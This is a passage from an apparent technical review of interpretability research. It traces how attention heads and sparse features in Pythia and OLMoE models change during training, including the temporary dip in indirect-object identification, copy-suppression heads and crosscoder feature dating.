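However, a head that becomes a sink can still contribute to induction. In the finished Pythia-410M, L11H14 attends most selectively to the first token, with a score of 287, but it also has an induction score of 124. Removing this head alone halves the model's accuracy on the test. The heads that stopped mattering in Pythia-1B had become sinks and also lost much of their induction pattern.

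The test also can't rule out that the three former induction heads serve as backups. Xu removed them while the final circuit was intact, and the final heads may have been sufficient on their own. Removing both groups together would show whether the former heads can still contribute when the final heads are missing.

Low accuracy makes the comparison over time harder to interpret. The finished Pythia-1B gets only 81 of the 2,000 test sequences right (4.05%), so removing heads can't lower its accuracy by more than 4.05 points. At the earlier checkpoint, removing three heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, so the intact model must have scored at least 10.2%. By the same reasoning, OLMoE's accuracy was at least 10.3% at its early checkpoint, compared with 4.80% at the end.

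Xu concludes that the ability to do induction is stable while the heads that perform it change. But accuracy on Xu's test fell by more than half in both models. Pythia-1B may have kept the ability but started suppressing copying in random text. That would fit the unexplained rise in accuracy to 36% when Xu removed one random group of eleven heads.

Random controls also weaken the evidence from the group results for OLMoE. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing four random heads from the layers of the final circuit lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, compared with 4.8 points for removing the circuit itself. The 4-point drop from removing the three former induction heads is therefore weak evidence on its own. The result for L6H1 is more convincing because removing this single head lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, about two thirds of the total, and the random controls in that comparison had much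 smaller effects.

### Why a duplicate-token head can still help with induction

In the pattern A B ... A, a duplicate-token head attends to the first A, while an induction head attends to the next token, B. Heads L6H1 and L7H15 both made this one-token shift during OLMoE's training.

Xu argues that these heads moved to another step of the same mechanism. To predict what comes after the second A, the model has to find the first A, and a duplicate-token head can supply its location. A head in a later layer could then attend to the position after the first A and copy B. The order of the layers is consistent with this. Three of OLMoE's four final induction heads are in later layers than L6H1, and all four are in later layers than L3H15, the head that stayed a duplicate-token head throughout training and whose removal caused a 3.2-point drop.

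The standard two-step account of induction doesn't require any head to attend to the first A, because the induction head finds B using the previous-token head's label. OLMoE may use duplicate-token heads as an additional route, but Xu's removal experiments show only that L6H1 and L3H15 matter for the task, not which later heads use their output. Path patching from L6H1 to the final induction heads would test the proposed explanation.

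Whatever the route, the induction screen misses these heads, which makes OLMoE's mechanism look less stable than it was. If we count L6H1 and L7H15 in the final circuit, its similarity to the first circuit rises from 2/7 to 4/7, or 0.57. The higher figure assumes that L7H15 also still matters, but Xu reports the effect of removing a head separately only for L6H1.

OLMoE is the only one of the three models in which induction heads became duplicate-token heads. It is a mixture-of-experts model, but Xu doesn't claim that this design caused the change. Each model comes from a single training run, so the same heads might have become sinks in another run of OLMoE.

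Heads may also behave differently on ordinary text than on random tokens. Xu tested OLMoE's final circuit on web text, where removing it reduced accuracy on repeated words 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. There is no such test for the earlier checkpoints, so a head that dropped out of the circuit on random tokens may still have helped the model repeat ordinary phrases.

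### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Induction heads in the Pythia models may also turn into function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt plotted the induction and function-vector scores of individual heads in seven Pythia models. Many heads that ended training with high function-vector scores had started with induction scores comparable to those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then gradually declined as their function-vector scores rose.

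Yin and Steinhardt don't say how many heads made this change. They refer to "many" heads in the abstract, "some" in their summary of findings and "multiple instances" in the discussion. Their plots cover the top 2% of heads by each score, which comes to about 60 function-vector heads across the seven models, about 40 of them in the two largest. The change could have occurred in a small minority of those heads or in most of them.

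They also report that no heads change in the opposite direction, because heads that end as induction heads have low function-vector scores throughout training. But function-vector scores are generally low until about step 16,000, long after induction heads have formed. To change in the opposite direction, a head would have to become a function-vector head late in training and then lose that role while function-vector heads as a whole were still getting stronger. The absence of such cases is therefore only weak evidence that induction is a stepping stone to the function-vector role.

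Yin and Steinhardt consider another explanation, that function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. In that case, a head's induction score could fall because its attention spreads across more positions as it takes on new functions, even if it still performs induction. This would help explain why induction and function-vector scores are correlated in finished models. Seven of the 12 models they studied have no head that ranks in the top 2% on both scores, but function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

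They doubt this explanation because removing function-vector heads damages few-shot learning even when the strongest induction heads stay in place. If induction were essential to function-vector heads, they argue, those without strong induction scores should matter less. But their experiment spared only the top 2% of heads by induction score. It would still have removed a function-vector head at the 93rd percentile, which may have been doing some induction.

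The plots alone don't show whether a head abandons induction or adds another function to it. Researchers could use Xu's approach to investigate this. They could remove the changing heads at an early checkpoint and again at the end of training, measuring copying and few-shot accuracy each time. Removing the heads at the end of training would still affect copying if they had combined the two functions, but not if they had abandoned induction.

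A falling induction score may also mean that a head now copies larger units. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names rather than single tokens. For example, suppose a model is about to copy "waxwing", which its tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". An ordinary induction head helps predict "w", while a concept induction head attends to "wing", the last token, and carries information about the whole word.

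To find these heads, Feucht and colleagues copied each head's output from a prompt that repeated a word into one that did not, and measured whether the word's second token became more likely. They copied the output at the position just before the word's first token, so a head that made the second token more likely was probably carrying information about more than the next token.

In Llama-2-7B, moving the outputs of concept induction heads from one translation prompt to another changed only which word the model translated, while moving the outputs of function-vector heads changed only the language of the answer. The same head can have both roles, though. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues tested, one head had the highest concept induction score and the highest function-vector score.

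Some of the strongest concept induction heads in OLMo-2-7B copied single tokens earlier in training, which suggests that they developed from ordinary induction heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, the only Pythia model that Feucht and colleagues examined.

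## Interventions on early checkpoints: why name prediction first gets worse

The role changes described so far left the models' abilities largely intact, but name prediction gets worse before it gets better while the IOI circuit forms. For a while, Pythia models choose the wrong name more than half the time. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin attribute this to name-copying heads that are already active when the head that later suppresses the repeated name has barely formed.

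### Worse than guessing

Dahiya and Blondin compare only the two names in the prompt. In the standard prompt, where John gives Mary a drink, a model is right if its logit for "Mary" is higher than its logit for "John", so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The models start near 50%, fall well below it, and later get nearly every prompt right.

| Model | Lowest accuracy | Step | Mean logit difference at that step |
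|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 31.7% | 2000 | −0.753 |
| Pythia-410M | 29.3% | 2000 | −0.702 |
| Pythia-1B | 36.3% | 1000 | −0.543 |

The published checkpoints show only that Pythia-160M's low point falls between steps 1000 and 3000. Dahiya and Blondin therefore also used a separately trained 160M model with checkpoints every 50 steps around the transition. Its low point came at step 2850.

The models' accuracy is low because they give the repeated name a higher probability than the right name, but both probabilities are small. At step 2000, Pythia-160M gives the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%. On 98.7% of the prompts, its most likely next token is neither name.

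Meanwhile, the model got better at predicting text in general. Its loss on a fixed sample of the Pile fell from 3.73 at step 1000 to 3.14 at step 2000 and 2.96 at step 3000. Researchers had seen this kind of divergence before, but only in models' answers. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) found eight tasks on which Pythia-12B got worse during training while its general performance stayed high. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task on which most models' accuracy fell and then recovered within a single training run.

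The dip also occurs on sentences other than the standard ones. With new names and templates, Pythia-160M's accuracy at step 2000 was 34.2%. On 34 hand-written sentences with more varied grammar, the model got only one right (2.9%). When each name was two tokens long, it favoured the right name on 7.5% of prompts at step 2000 and only 26.7% at step 3000, so the step at which the dip ends also depends on the prompts.

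### Disrupting the second mention

Dahiya and Blondin first looked for where the harmful information is in the prompt. They ran Pythia-160M on the usual prompt but replaced the residual stream at the second "John", in layers 3 to 5, with the stream from a prompt in which a third person, such as Alice, gives the drink. They also tried replacing it with a random vector of the same length. The table shows the mean logit difference.

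| Residual stream at the second mention | Step 2000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.753 | +3.790 |
| From the "Alice" prompt | +0.200 | −0.333 |
| Random vector | +0.167 | −0.336 |

Disrupting this position improves name prediction in the early model but ruins it in the finished one. The random vector has almost the same effect, so the change comes from losing the original information rather than from introducing the name Alice.

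An intervention that hides the repetition leaves nothing to favour either name, so it should bring the average difference close to zero, raising it when it is negative and lowering it when it is positive. The effect will therefore reverse almost automatically in a model that first prefers the repeated name and later avoids it. The experiment also shows that, in both periods, the information that makes the model favour one name passes through the second mention in these layers.

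Random vectors at three other positions changed the logit difference in the same direction early and late in training. At the first "John" they raised it by about 2.1 both times, and at "Mary" they lowered it both times. Dahiya and Blondin also tested the token just after the first "John" as a structural control, where the random vector lowered the difference by 0.815 early and by 4.450 in the finished model. That position isn't neutral, because a previous-token head writes the information there that induction heads use to detect the repetition. A large drop is therefore expected once the circuit is mature.

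*Detection Without Suppression*, an earlier workshop paper on the same dip, reported that swapping in the matched state at another position had an effect of exactly 0.000. If that position came before the second mention, the result was guaranteed, because the two prompts are identical up to the second mention and later tokens can't affect the model's state at earlier positions. Random replacement is a more useful control.

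In the workshop paper, a simple classifier trained on the residual stream at the second mention separated repeated from new names with 99% accuracy during the dip, so the information that a name is repeated is present even while the model fails. But the same method reached about 89% on an untrained model, so most of that accuracy doesn't come from learning. Dahiya and Blondin later removed the direction that such a classifier uses, and the model's accuracy at step 2000 fell from 31.7% to 23.0% at the strongest setting, so this signal isn't the cause of the errors.

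Two mentions of a name raise its logit by less than the sum of the increases from each mention alone, so the model gives no extra boost when the mentions match. This holds in all three released models and in the separately trained one. The simplest reading is that each mention gives the model another chance to copy the name, and "John" wins because it occurs twice. A model could make this mistake without using the fact that the name is repeated.

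### Heads that copy the wrong name

To find the heads responsible, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in turn at the low point. They kept a head if replacing it made the right name more probable and also improved what they call the three-name margin:

$$\text{margin}_3 = \ell(\text{Mary}) - \max\{\ell(\text{John}),\ \ell(\text{Alice})\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the logit at the end of the prompt, and Alice stands for any name that doesn't appear in the prompt. The margin is stricter than the ordinary logit difference, which improves whenever the logit for "John" falls, even if an unrelated name takes its place.

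They then kept the list of heads fixed and tested the whole group on prompts with other names and templates. At the end of each prompt, they replaced every head's output with that head's average output over a separate set of prompts in which no name was repeated. Averaging over many names matters because an output from a single prompt could carry a particular name, and the model might improve just because of that name.

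| Model | Heads in the group | Change in logit difference | Change in three-name margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 21 of 144 | +0.804 (0.529 to 1.132) | +0.501 (0.209 to 0.846) |
| Pythia-410M | 17 of 384 | +0.285 (0.179 to 0.388) | +0.226 (0.103 to 0.345) |
| Pythia-1B | 22 of 128 | +0.381 (0.165 to 0.640) | +0.139 (−0.064 to 0.404) |
| 160M, separately trained | 12 of 144 | +0.180 (0.004 to 0.362) | +0.115 (−0.072 to 0.292) |

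The ranges are 95% intervals that account for prompts sharing a template. They are rough because each is based on only three or four groups of templates.

In every model, these heads increase the repeated name's lead over the correct one. The three-name margin is weaker evidence because its interval includes zero for Pythia-1B and the separately trained model. In those two models, the heads may be boosting "John" without making "Mary" a worse answer than a name from outside the prompt.

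Dahiya and Blondin also compared the chosen heads with 200 other groups of heads from the same layers, matched on properties such as how much they attend to each name. In the released 160M model, replacing the chosen heads improved the logit difference on these prompts by 1.092, while replacing a matched group never improved it by more than 0.056. In the separately trained model, the chosen heads were barely ahead, with an improvement of 0.319 compared with 0.316 for the best matched group. On the three-name margin, at least one matched group did better than the chosen heads. The comparison was also biased in favour of the chosen heads, because the matched groups were drawn only from heads that had failed the original screen.

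These results show that the heads make name prediction worse, but not what information they carry. A head might make "John" more likely because it copies the name it attends to, or because it responds in some less specific way to a name occurring twice. To distinguish these explanations, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the heads' value vectors (the content a head carries away from a position) at the first mention with those from a prompt that had the other name there. They left the second mention and the rest of the model unchanged.

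The best evidence that the heads copy names is that their support moved to the substituted name. In Pythia-160M, the logit of the repeated name fell by 2.025 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.257. The three-name margin improved by 0.972 in that model, 0.596 in the 410M model, 0.212 in the 1B model and 0.412 in the separately trained model. This time, all four intervals were above zero.

Several of the 21 heads in Pythia-160M have known roles later in training. Tigges and colleagues saw L4H6 become a name-mover head at around step 2000, and it later stops copying names. L5H9 later becomes the successor head. L8H2 and L10H7 are two of the four name-mover heads that Haklay and colleagues list for the finished circuit, so half of the heads that eventually promote the correct name were promoting the wrong one at step 2000.

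The group's harmful effect also fades as the model recovers, and in the released 160M model the group eventually becomes helpful. Some of these heads may copy names in much the same way throughout training, with the rest of the circuit later directing them to the right name.

### The suppressing head forms late

To find out what ends the dip, Dahiya and Blondin worked backward from the finished model. They replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and selected the head whose replacement reduced the logit difference most. In Pythia-160M this is L8H9, whose replacement reduces the logit difference from 3.790 to 1.131. The head attends from the end of the prompt to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John", much like the copy-suppression heads that help with IOI in other analyses of Pythia.

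They then looked up the same head at earlier checkpoints:

| Step | Attention to the second mention | Direct effect on the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2000 (low point) | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

At the low point, the head gives almost no attention to the second mention, about an eighth of the 0.07 it would give if it spread its attention evenly over a 14-token prompt. A thousand steps later, most of its attention is on the second mention. The head's direct effect develops more slowly, reaching only 22% of its final value by step 3000, when attention has reached 91%.

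The same pattern appears in Pythia-410M, where attention from the selected head, L12H12, rises from 0.062 at the low point to 0.722 at step 3000 before settling at 0.336. Pythia-1B's L11H0 has only two measurements, 0.014 at the low point and 0.527 at the end.

Because this search worked backward from the finished model, it could have missed a head that suppressed the name only early in training. Dahiya and Blondin partly address this by testing larger groups of heads. In the separately trained 160M model, they applied the same intervention to the copying heads and to a group of 15 suppressing heads. The copying heads were reliably harmful from step 1800, while the suppressing heads were reliably helpful only from step 6000. But these 15 heads were also found by searching the finished model, so that search could have missed the same kind of head.

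Accuracy in that model began to improve after step 2850, more than 3,000 steps before the suppressing heads had a clear combined effect. Either their effect was at first too small to detect, or something else started the recovery.

### Moving a finished head into an early model

Dahiya and Blondin used a parameter transplant to test whether the suppressing head, which grows stronger as accuracy recovers, causes the recovery. They copied the head's weights from step 143,000 (the matrices and biases that set its attention and output) into the same head at the early checkpoint where accuracy was lowest. They left every other weight unchanged and ran the early model normally, so the transplanted head computed its output from the early model's own residual stream.

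In Pythia-160M, the logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849. Since the finished model reaches +3.790, the transplant closed about a third of the distance:

$$\frac{0.849 - (-0.753)}{3.790 - (-0.753)} = \frac{1.602}{4.543} \approx 35\%$$

| Model | Head | Low point | After the transplant | End of training | Distance closed | Accuracy after the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | L8H9 | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35% | 69% |
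| Pythia-410M | L12H12 | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 68% | 89% |
| Pythia-1B | L11H0 | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 41% | 81% |

Transplanting just one of the finished model's 144 heads into the early model is enough to make it usually pick the right name, where before it usually picked the wrong one. The head can work there only if the early layers, after less than 2% of their training, already represent names in roughly the way the finished model does. The transplant will work less well where the early representations differ, so 35% may understate what the head contributes.

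Transplanting the mature weights of unrelated heads doesn't help. Eight randomly chosen heads together closed −4.7%, 10.7% and 5.9% of the distance in the three models. The random selection excluded the 20 heads that most directly promote the right name, however, so heads other than the suppressing head could still help. In Pythia-410M, transplanting the suppressing head alone closed 68% of the distance, and adding the eight heads that most strongly promote the right name raised this to 88%.

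The early L8H9 isn't just a weaker version of the later head. When Dahiya and Blondin multiplied its output by 16, accuracy rose only from 31.7% to 36.3%.

The finished models can also usually predict the right name without the head. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the head's output with its average at the end of training, accuracy was still 78% in the 160M model, 90% in the 410M model and 99% in the 1B model. By then, other components also contribute to the right answer.

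What the head responds to is less certain. In the standard prompts, the repeated name is always the last name before the answer, so a head that made the most recent name less likely would do as well as one that recognized a repetition. In an experiment that comes close to separating the two, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the first layer's MLP at the second mention with its output from a prompt that had another name there. In Pythia this MLP receives only the token at its own position, so the swap makes the second "John" look partly like a different name. L8H9's attention to that position fell from 0.93 to 0.68. The match between the names seems to matter somewhat, but the head still attends mostly to the second mention.

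### Other training runs, models and tasks

The full account (harmful copying, a suppressing head that forms later, and a transplant that repairs much of the damage) rests on Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Dahiya and Blondin checked parts of it in many other settings:

| Setting | Wrong preference early in training | Heads tested | Effect of disrupting the input or its state reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
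| Nine PolyPythia runs at 160M | Yes, accuracy 14.7% to 36.3% | None | Not tested |
| Pythia-2.8B, 6.9B and 12B | Yes, accuracy 29.7%, 32.3% and 42.0% | None | Yes |
| Two GPT-2 runs | Yes | Suppressing | Yes |
| OLMo-1B | Yes, accuracy 43.7% | None | Yes |
| Greater-than, three Pythia models | In 160M and 1B only | None | Yes |
| Factual recall | Yes, accuracy 8.3% | Suppressing | Not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement | No | None | No |

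The nine PolyPythia runs are retrainings of Pythia-160M with a different seed, data order or initial weights. All nine have the dip, with an average low of 27.7%, so it isn't an accident of one run. Replacing the second mention with a third name improved the logit difference in every run, by 1.076 on average. This brought the average logit difference to about zero, as expected when each of the two names appears only once. These results support the view that the dip depends on repetition, but they don't show which heads cause it.

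The three largest Pythia models also show a dip and a reversal, though the reversal adds little to the dip for the reason given earlier. Dahiya and Blondin also replaced the first MLP's output in five sizes from 70M to 1.4B, which improved the logit difference at every low point. They take this as evidence that the first MLP carries repetition-sensitive information, but that MLP's input contains only the current token, so its output can't depend on whether a name occurred before. The result does show that making the second "John" look less like "John" helps the early model.

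The two GPT-2 runs fit the full account more closely. At step 1500, both models preferred the wrong name, and replacing the head that later became the main suppressor changed the logit difference by only −0.002. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered it by 1.928 in one run and 1.506 in the other. The suppressing head differed between the runs, but in both it formed after the preference for the wrong name. Dahiya and Blondin did not run the copying tests on these models.

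Among the language models, OLMo-1B provides the weakest evidence. The intervention at the second mention improved its early logit difference by only 0.045, a fifth of the improvement needed to remove the wrong preference. Most of that preference must reach the output some other way, perhaps through layers that the intervention didn't cover.

On the greater-than task, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the state at the last two digits of the starting year with the state from a prompt with a different year. This raised the score at step 1000 and lowered it at the end of training in all three models. Copying could also explain why the original state hurts the score early in training on this task, because repeating the starting year counts as a wrong answer. Nobody has tested this, and Pythia-410M was already slightly above chance at step 1000.

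Accuracy dips most on factual recall. The prompts state one country's capital, then another's, and then return to the first country. Accuracy fell from 57% at step 512 to 8% at step 3000, and ended at 92%. The main suppressing head from the finished model had almost no effect during the dip. Copying the most recent capital would explain the errors, but there are no copying tests for this task either.

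On subject-verb agreement, replacing the state at the misleading noun changed the score by about 0.02 throughout training, and the effect never reversed. This fits the evidence that models learn agreement early. In Yao and colleagues' ten versions of Pythia-410M, median accuracy on agreement was 96.9% at step 2000. The released Pythia-410M got 29% of the IOI prompts right at that step, so the dip in name prediction is not a general weakness of models at this stage.

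### Parts that don't strengthen together

Tigges and colleagues found that the heads for a task emerge together with the ability, and that performance seldom falls much once a model starts to learn. The dip doesn't strictly contradict either finding, because it comes before the ability and their dates are too coarse to show the order of events. They place both name-mover and copy-suppression heads between 2 and 8 billion tokens, while the dip in Pythia-160M is lowest at 4.2 billion and the model's copy-suppression head attends to the right place by 6.3 billion.

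Heads that copy names are present at step 2000, and the model does worse than guessing partly because of them. This weakens the inference from timing to cause. The copy score that Tigges and colleagues use for name-mover heads would not show this problem because it ignores where a head attends. A head that copies "John" when the answer is "Mary" can get the maximum score, so the sum of these scores rises even while the heads are making the model's predictions worse.

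The low point at step 2000 might also be a better place to extract a circuit than it seems. Extraction is usually unreliable before a model can do the task because the model has no clear preference to explain, but at step 2000 it clearly prefers the wrong name. If corrupting a prompt swaps which name is repeated, the average logit difference should change from about −0.75 to about +0.75. The extracted circuit would describe how the model reaches the wrong answer, and its overlap with the circuit at step 5000 would show how much of it the later circuit reuses.

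### Why copying comes first

Dahiya and Blondin don't establish why copying develops before suppression, but they suggest two possible reasons. Suppression may be useless until copying has produced a wrong candidate to suppress, or copying may improve predictions on the training text sooner and more often.

The transplant fits the first idea, that suppression depends on copying, because a finished suppressing head is useful at step 2000, when copying is already in place. Transplanting the same head into the step 512 checkpoint would be a sharper test. If the first idea is right, the head should have little effect there. If it already pushed the model towards the right name, the later development of suppression would need another explanation. A lack of effect would be harder to interpret, because the representations of names at step 512 may be too undeveloped for the head to use.

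For the second idea, Dahiya and Blondin trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia text and replaced a share of the sequences with IOI-like examples. They then tested the models on names absent from those examples.

| Share of sequences replaced | Lowest accuracy during the dip | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No recovery | 28.3% |
| 5% | 45.7% | 90.3% |
| 15% | 46.7% | 91.0% |
| 30% | No dip | 75.7% |

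The frequency of the task therefore affects whether there is a temporary dip. With no examples of the task, the model kept the wrong preference to the end of training, so ordinary text was enough to produce that preference but not to correct it. Two more small models, trained only on web text, had a similar bias against the right name for much of training and never developed a strong preference for it. In Pythia, ordinary text eventually corrects the preference. The small models may have lacked the necessary size, length of training or kind of text.

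A still simpler experiment used sequences of three symbols, in which the common rule is to repeat the last symbol and a rarer rule is to repeat the middle one. All ten models dipped below chance on the rare rule. This was nearly unavoidable, because a model that has learned only the common rule gets every rare case wrong, while guessing among 50 or 100 symbols is occasionally right. The experiment shows that an imbalance in the data can produce a dip, but not that it causes the dip in Pythia.

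Settling either idea requires changing how copying develops during training. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) describes a model that received no training signal from tokens an induction head could predict and developed fewer and weaker induction heads. According to the project's page, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, the model has a billion parameters, uses Pythia's training settings and was trained for 19,900 steps, long enough to cover the dip. Testing it on IOI would be informative but not decisive. The method still trains on the first token of every repeated phrase, including a name that recurs on its own, so the model could still learn to copy names. A cleaner test would withhold the training signal from repeated names and then check whether the suppressing head still forms.

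## Sparse features and weights followed through training

Most of the dates so far are for attention heads, but a head can be hard to date. L4H4 in Pythia-1B is both the model's strongest induction head and an attention sink, so no single date fits it. Tasks that depend mostly on MLPs, such as subject-verb agreement, have few named components to date. Some researchers therefore track features instead. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to something recognizable in the text, such as a plural noun or the opening of a sentence.

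A model seems to have more features than its vectors have entries, so the directions overlap and are hard to tell apart. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that separates them. It rewrites a vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so most features are inactive at any one position in a text. Researchers train the autoencoder to keep $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while using as few features as possible.

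### Lining up two dictionaries

If a researcher trains separate sparse autoencoders on a Pythia model at steps 1000 and 2000, feature 1,067 in one is unrelated to feature 1,067 in the other, because the numbering depends on random starting weights. Renumbering the features doesn't fully solve the problem. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that autoencoders with different random starts learn partly different features. A step-1000 feature with no counterpart at step 2000 may have vanished from the model, or the later autoencoder may have divided up the same activity differently. Circuit extraction has a similar weakness, because repeated searches of the same weights return different connections.

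One solution is to train the dictionaries separately and match their features afterwards. A forum post, *sparse features through time*, reports that this works across checkpoints of Pythia-70M, and that simpler features come earlier in training. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, use the same approach on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They correlate the activity of every pair of features over 20,000 token positions, choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and accept a pair if its correlation is at least 0.5. Because they compare activity rather than direction, they can follow a feature whose direction changes. But a fixed threshold can make a gradual change look sudden, because a feature whose correlation with its successor falls to 0.49 is counted as having disappeared and been replaced by a new one.

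In SAE-Track, the method that Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, each autoencoder instead starts from the trained weights of the previous checkpoint's autoencoder, so each feature keeps its number from one checkpoint to the next. Later autoencoders need less than a twentieth of the usual training. Xu and colleagues justify this with a proof that a single training step changes a model's activations only slightly, provided that gradients are bounded and the learning rate is small. However, most neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound on the change between them is a thousand times looser. Inherited weights might also preserve a feature that an autoencoder trained from scratch would not have, although control experiments with conventionally trained autoencoders gave similar results.

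In Pythia-410M, SAE-Track finds features for single tokens, such as "century", even before training. This is expected, because every occurrence of a token enters the model as the same vector, and random weights preserve some of that similarity. Features for broader concepts, such as user authentication in computer code, form later.

Xu and colleagues study how abruptly features form by taking the 25 text positions where a feature is most active in the final model. At each checkpoint, they measure how similar the model's vectors at these positions are to one another, compared with vectors at random positions. For most features, this measure rises smoothly. The method only tracks features that exist at the end of training, so it misses any that formed and later disappeared.

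### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It reads the activations of all the checkpoints on the same text, computes a single set of feature activities, and uses a separate decoder to reconstruct each checkpoint's activations:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c} W^{c}_{\text{enc}}\,x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^{c}_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^{c}_{\text{dec}}$$

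where $x_c$ is the vector at checkpoint $c$. Training minimizes

$$L = \sum_{c} \lVert x_c - \hat{x}_c \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{c}\sum_{i} f_i\,\lVert W^{c}_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) uses this form with $\lambda = 1$. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applies a further function to each product $f_i\lVert W^{c}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert$, which brings the penalty closer to a count of active features.

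The penalty makes it possible to date features. An active feature adds to the loss at every checkpoint where its decoder column is long. If the model lacks the feature at a checkpoint, shrinking the column there reduces the penalty and improves the reconstruction. The column's length therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

The shared activity is also a limitation, because a crosscoder feature has to be active on the same text at every checkpoint where it exists. If a detector for "woman" gradually became a detector for all nouns for people, the crosscoder would have to represent this as one feature fading while another grew. SAE-Track can record such a change as a shift in the meaning of one feature. Ge and colleagues argue that the training objective discourages a crosscoder from merging unrelated features or splitting shared ones, but they found that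 it had split a few very active features.

### Most features begin around step 1000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints that included all 20 before step 10,000. Most features fall into two groups. Some exist in the untrained model, drop suddenly and recover around step 128, and then slowly decay. The others begin to form mainly around step 1000 and reach full strength at various later steps, some gradually and some abruptly.

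In Pythia-160M, most of the features that emerge during training are present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. If that means 60% of all 32 checkpoints, most of these features must have formed by step 2000. A feature that formed at step 2000 and lasted to the end would be in 20 checkpoints (62.5%), while one that formed at step 3000 would be in 19 (59.4%).

Ge and colleagues also report that feature directions turn sharply around step 1000, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. Part of this turn is probably just the features forming, because a feature's decoder column is close to zero before the feature exists, and the direction of a column that short is mostly noise. The slower turning after step 1000 is more informative, and it agrees with SAE-Track, which finds that directions keep drifting after a feature's meaning has settled.

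More complex features tend to peak later. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate 100 features from 1 (simple) to 5 (complex), and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time. This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

They interpret the whole pattern as two phases, statistical learning and then feature learning, and connect it to earlier theories in which a network first fits its data and then compresses what it has learned. The name of the first phase fits work that He and colleagues cite, in which language models first predict from the frequencies of single tokens, then from pairs of neighbouring tokens, and only later from wider context.

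In Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues also used simple rules to pick out features that correspond to known mechanisms. Previous-token features appear between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which are active at the second A in a pattern A B ... A B and help predict B, appear mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The two-step account of induction predicts this order, but the features appear much later than induction heads, which form at around step 1,000.

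Both measurements can be right. A head counts as an induction head if it copies random tokens, while an induction feature might be active only for certain kinds of repeated content. One early head could produce many such features as the model learns finer distinctions in the text it copies. The crosscoder also covers only layer 16 of 32 and has 32,768 features, so it may have missed early induction features that were weak or in other layers.

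### Features behind subject-verb agreement

Bayazit and colleagues studied which features matter for a particular task at different points in training. They chose checkpoints of Pythia-1B by looking for changes in its accuracy on subject-verb agreement and in the similarity between its middle-layer activations at different checkpoints. Accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, with a smaller change at 1 billion. They therefore used the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. These figures are consistent with counting 2 million tokens per step, which would make the checkpoints steps 64, 512, 2000 and 143,000. Step 143,000 is the final checkpoint, and the exact count there is 299.9 billion tokens.

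They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of these checkpoints, then estimated how much each feature contributes to the right verb. The measure starts from

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong verb}) - \log p(\text{right verb})$$

The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the rise in $m$ when its activity is set to zero, so a positive effect means that the feature supports the right verb. Bayazit and colleagues approximate it with integrated gradients, the same technique that EAP-IG uses. To compare checkpoints, they divide each effect by the total:

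$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}$$

These are examples from the crosscoder for three of the checkpoints:

| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
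| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

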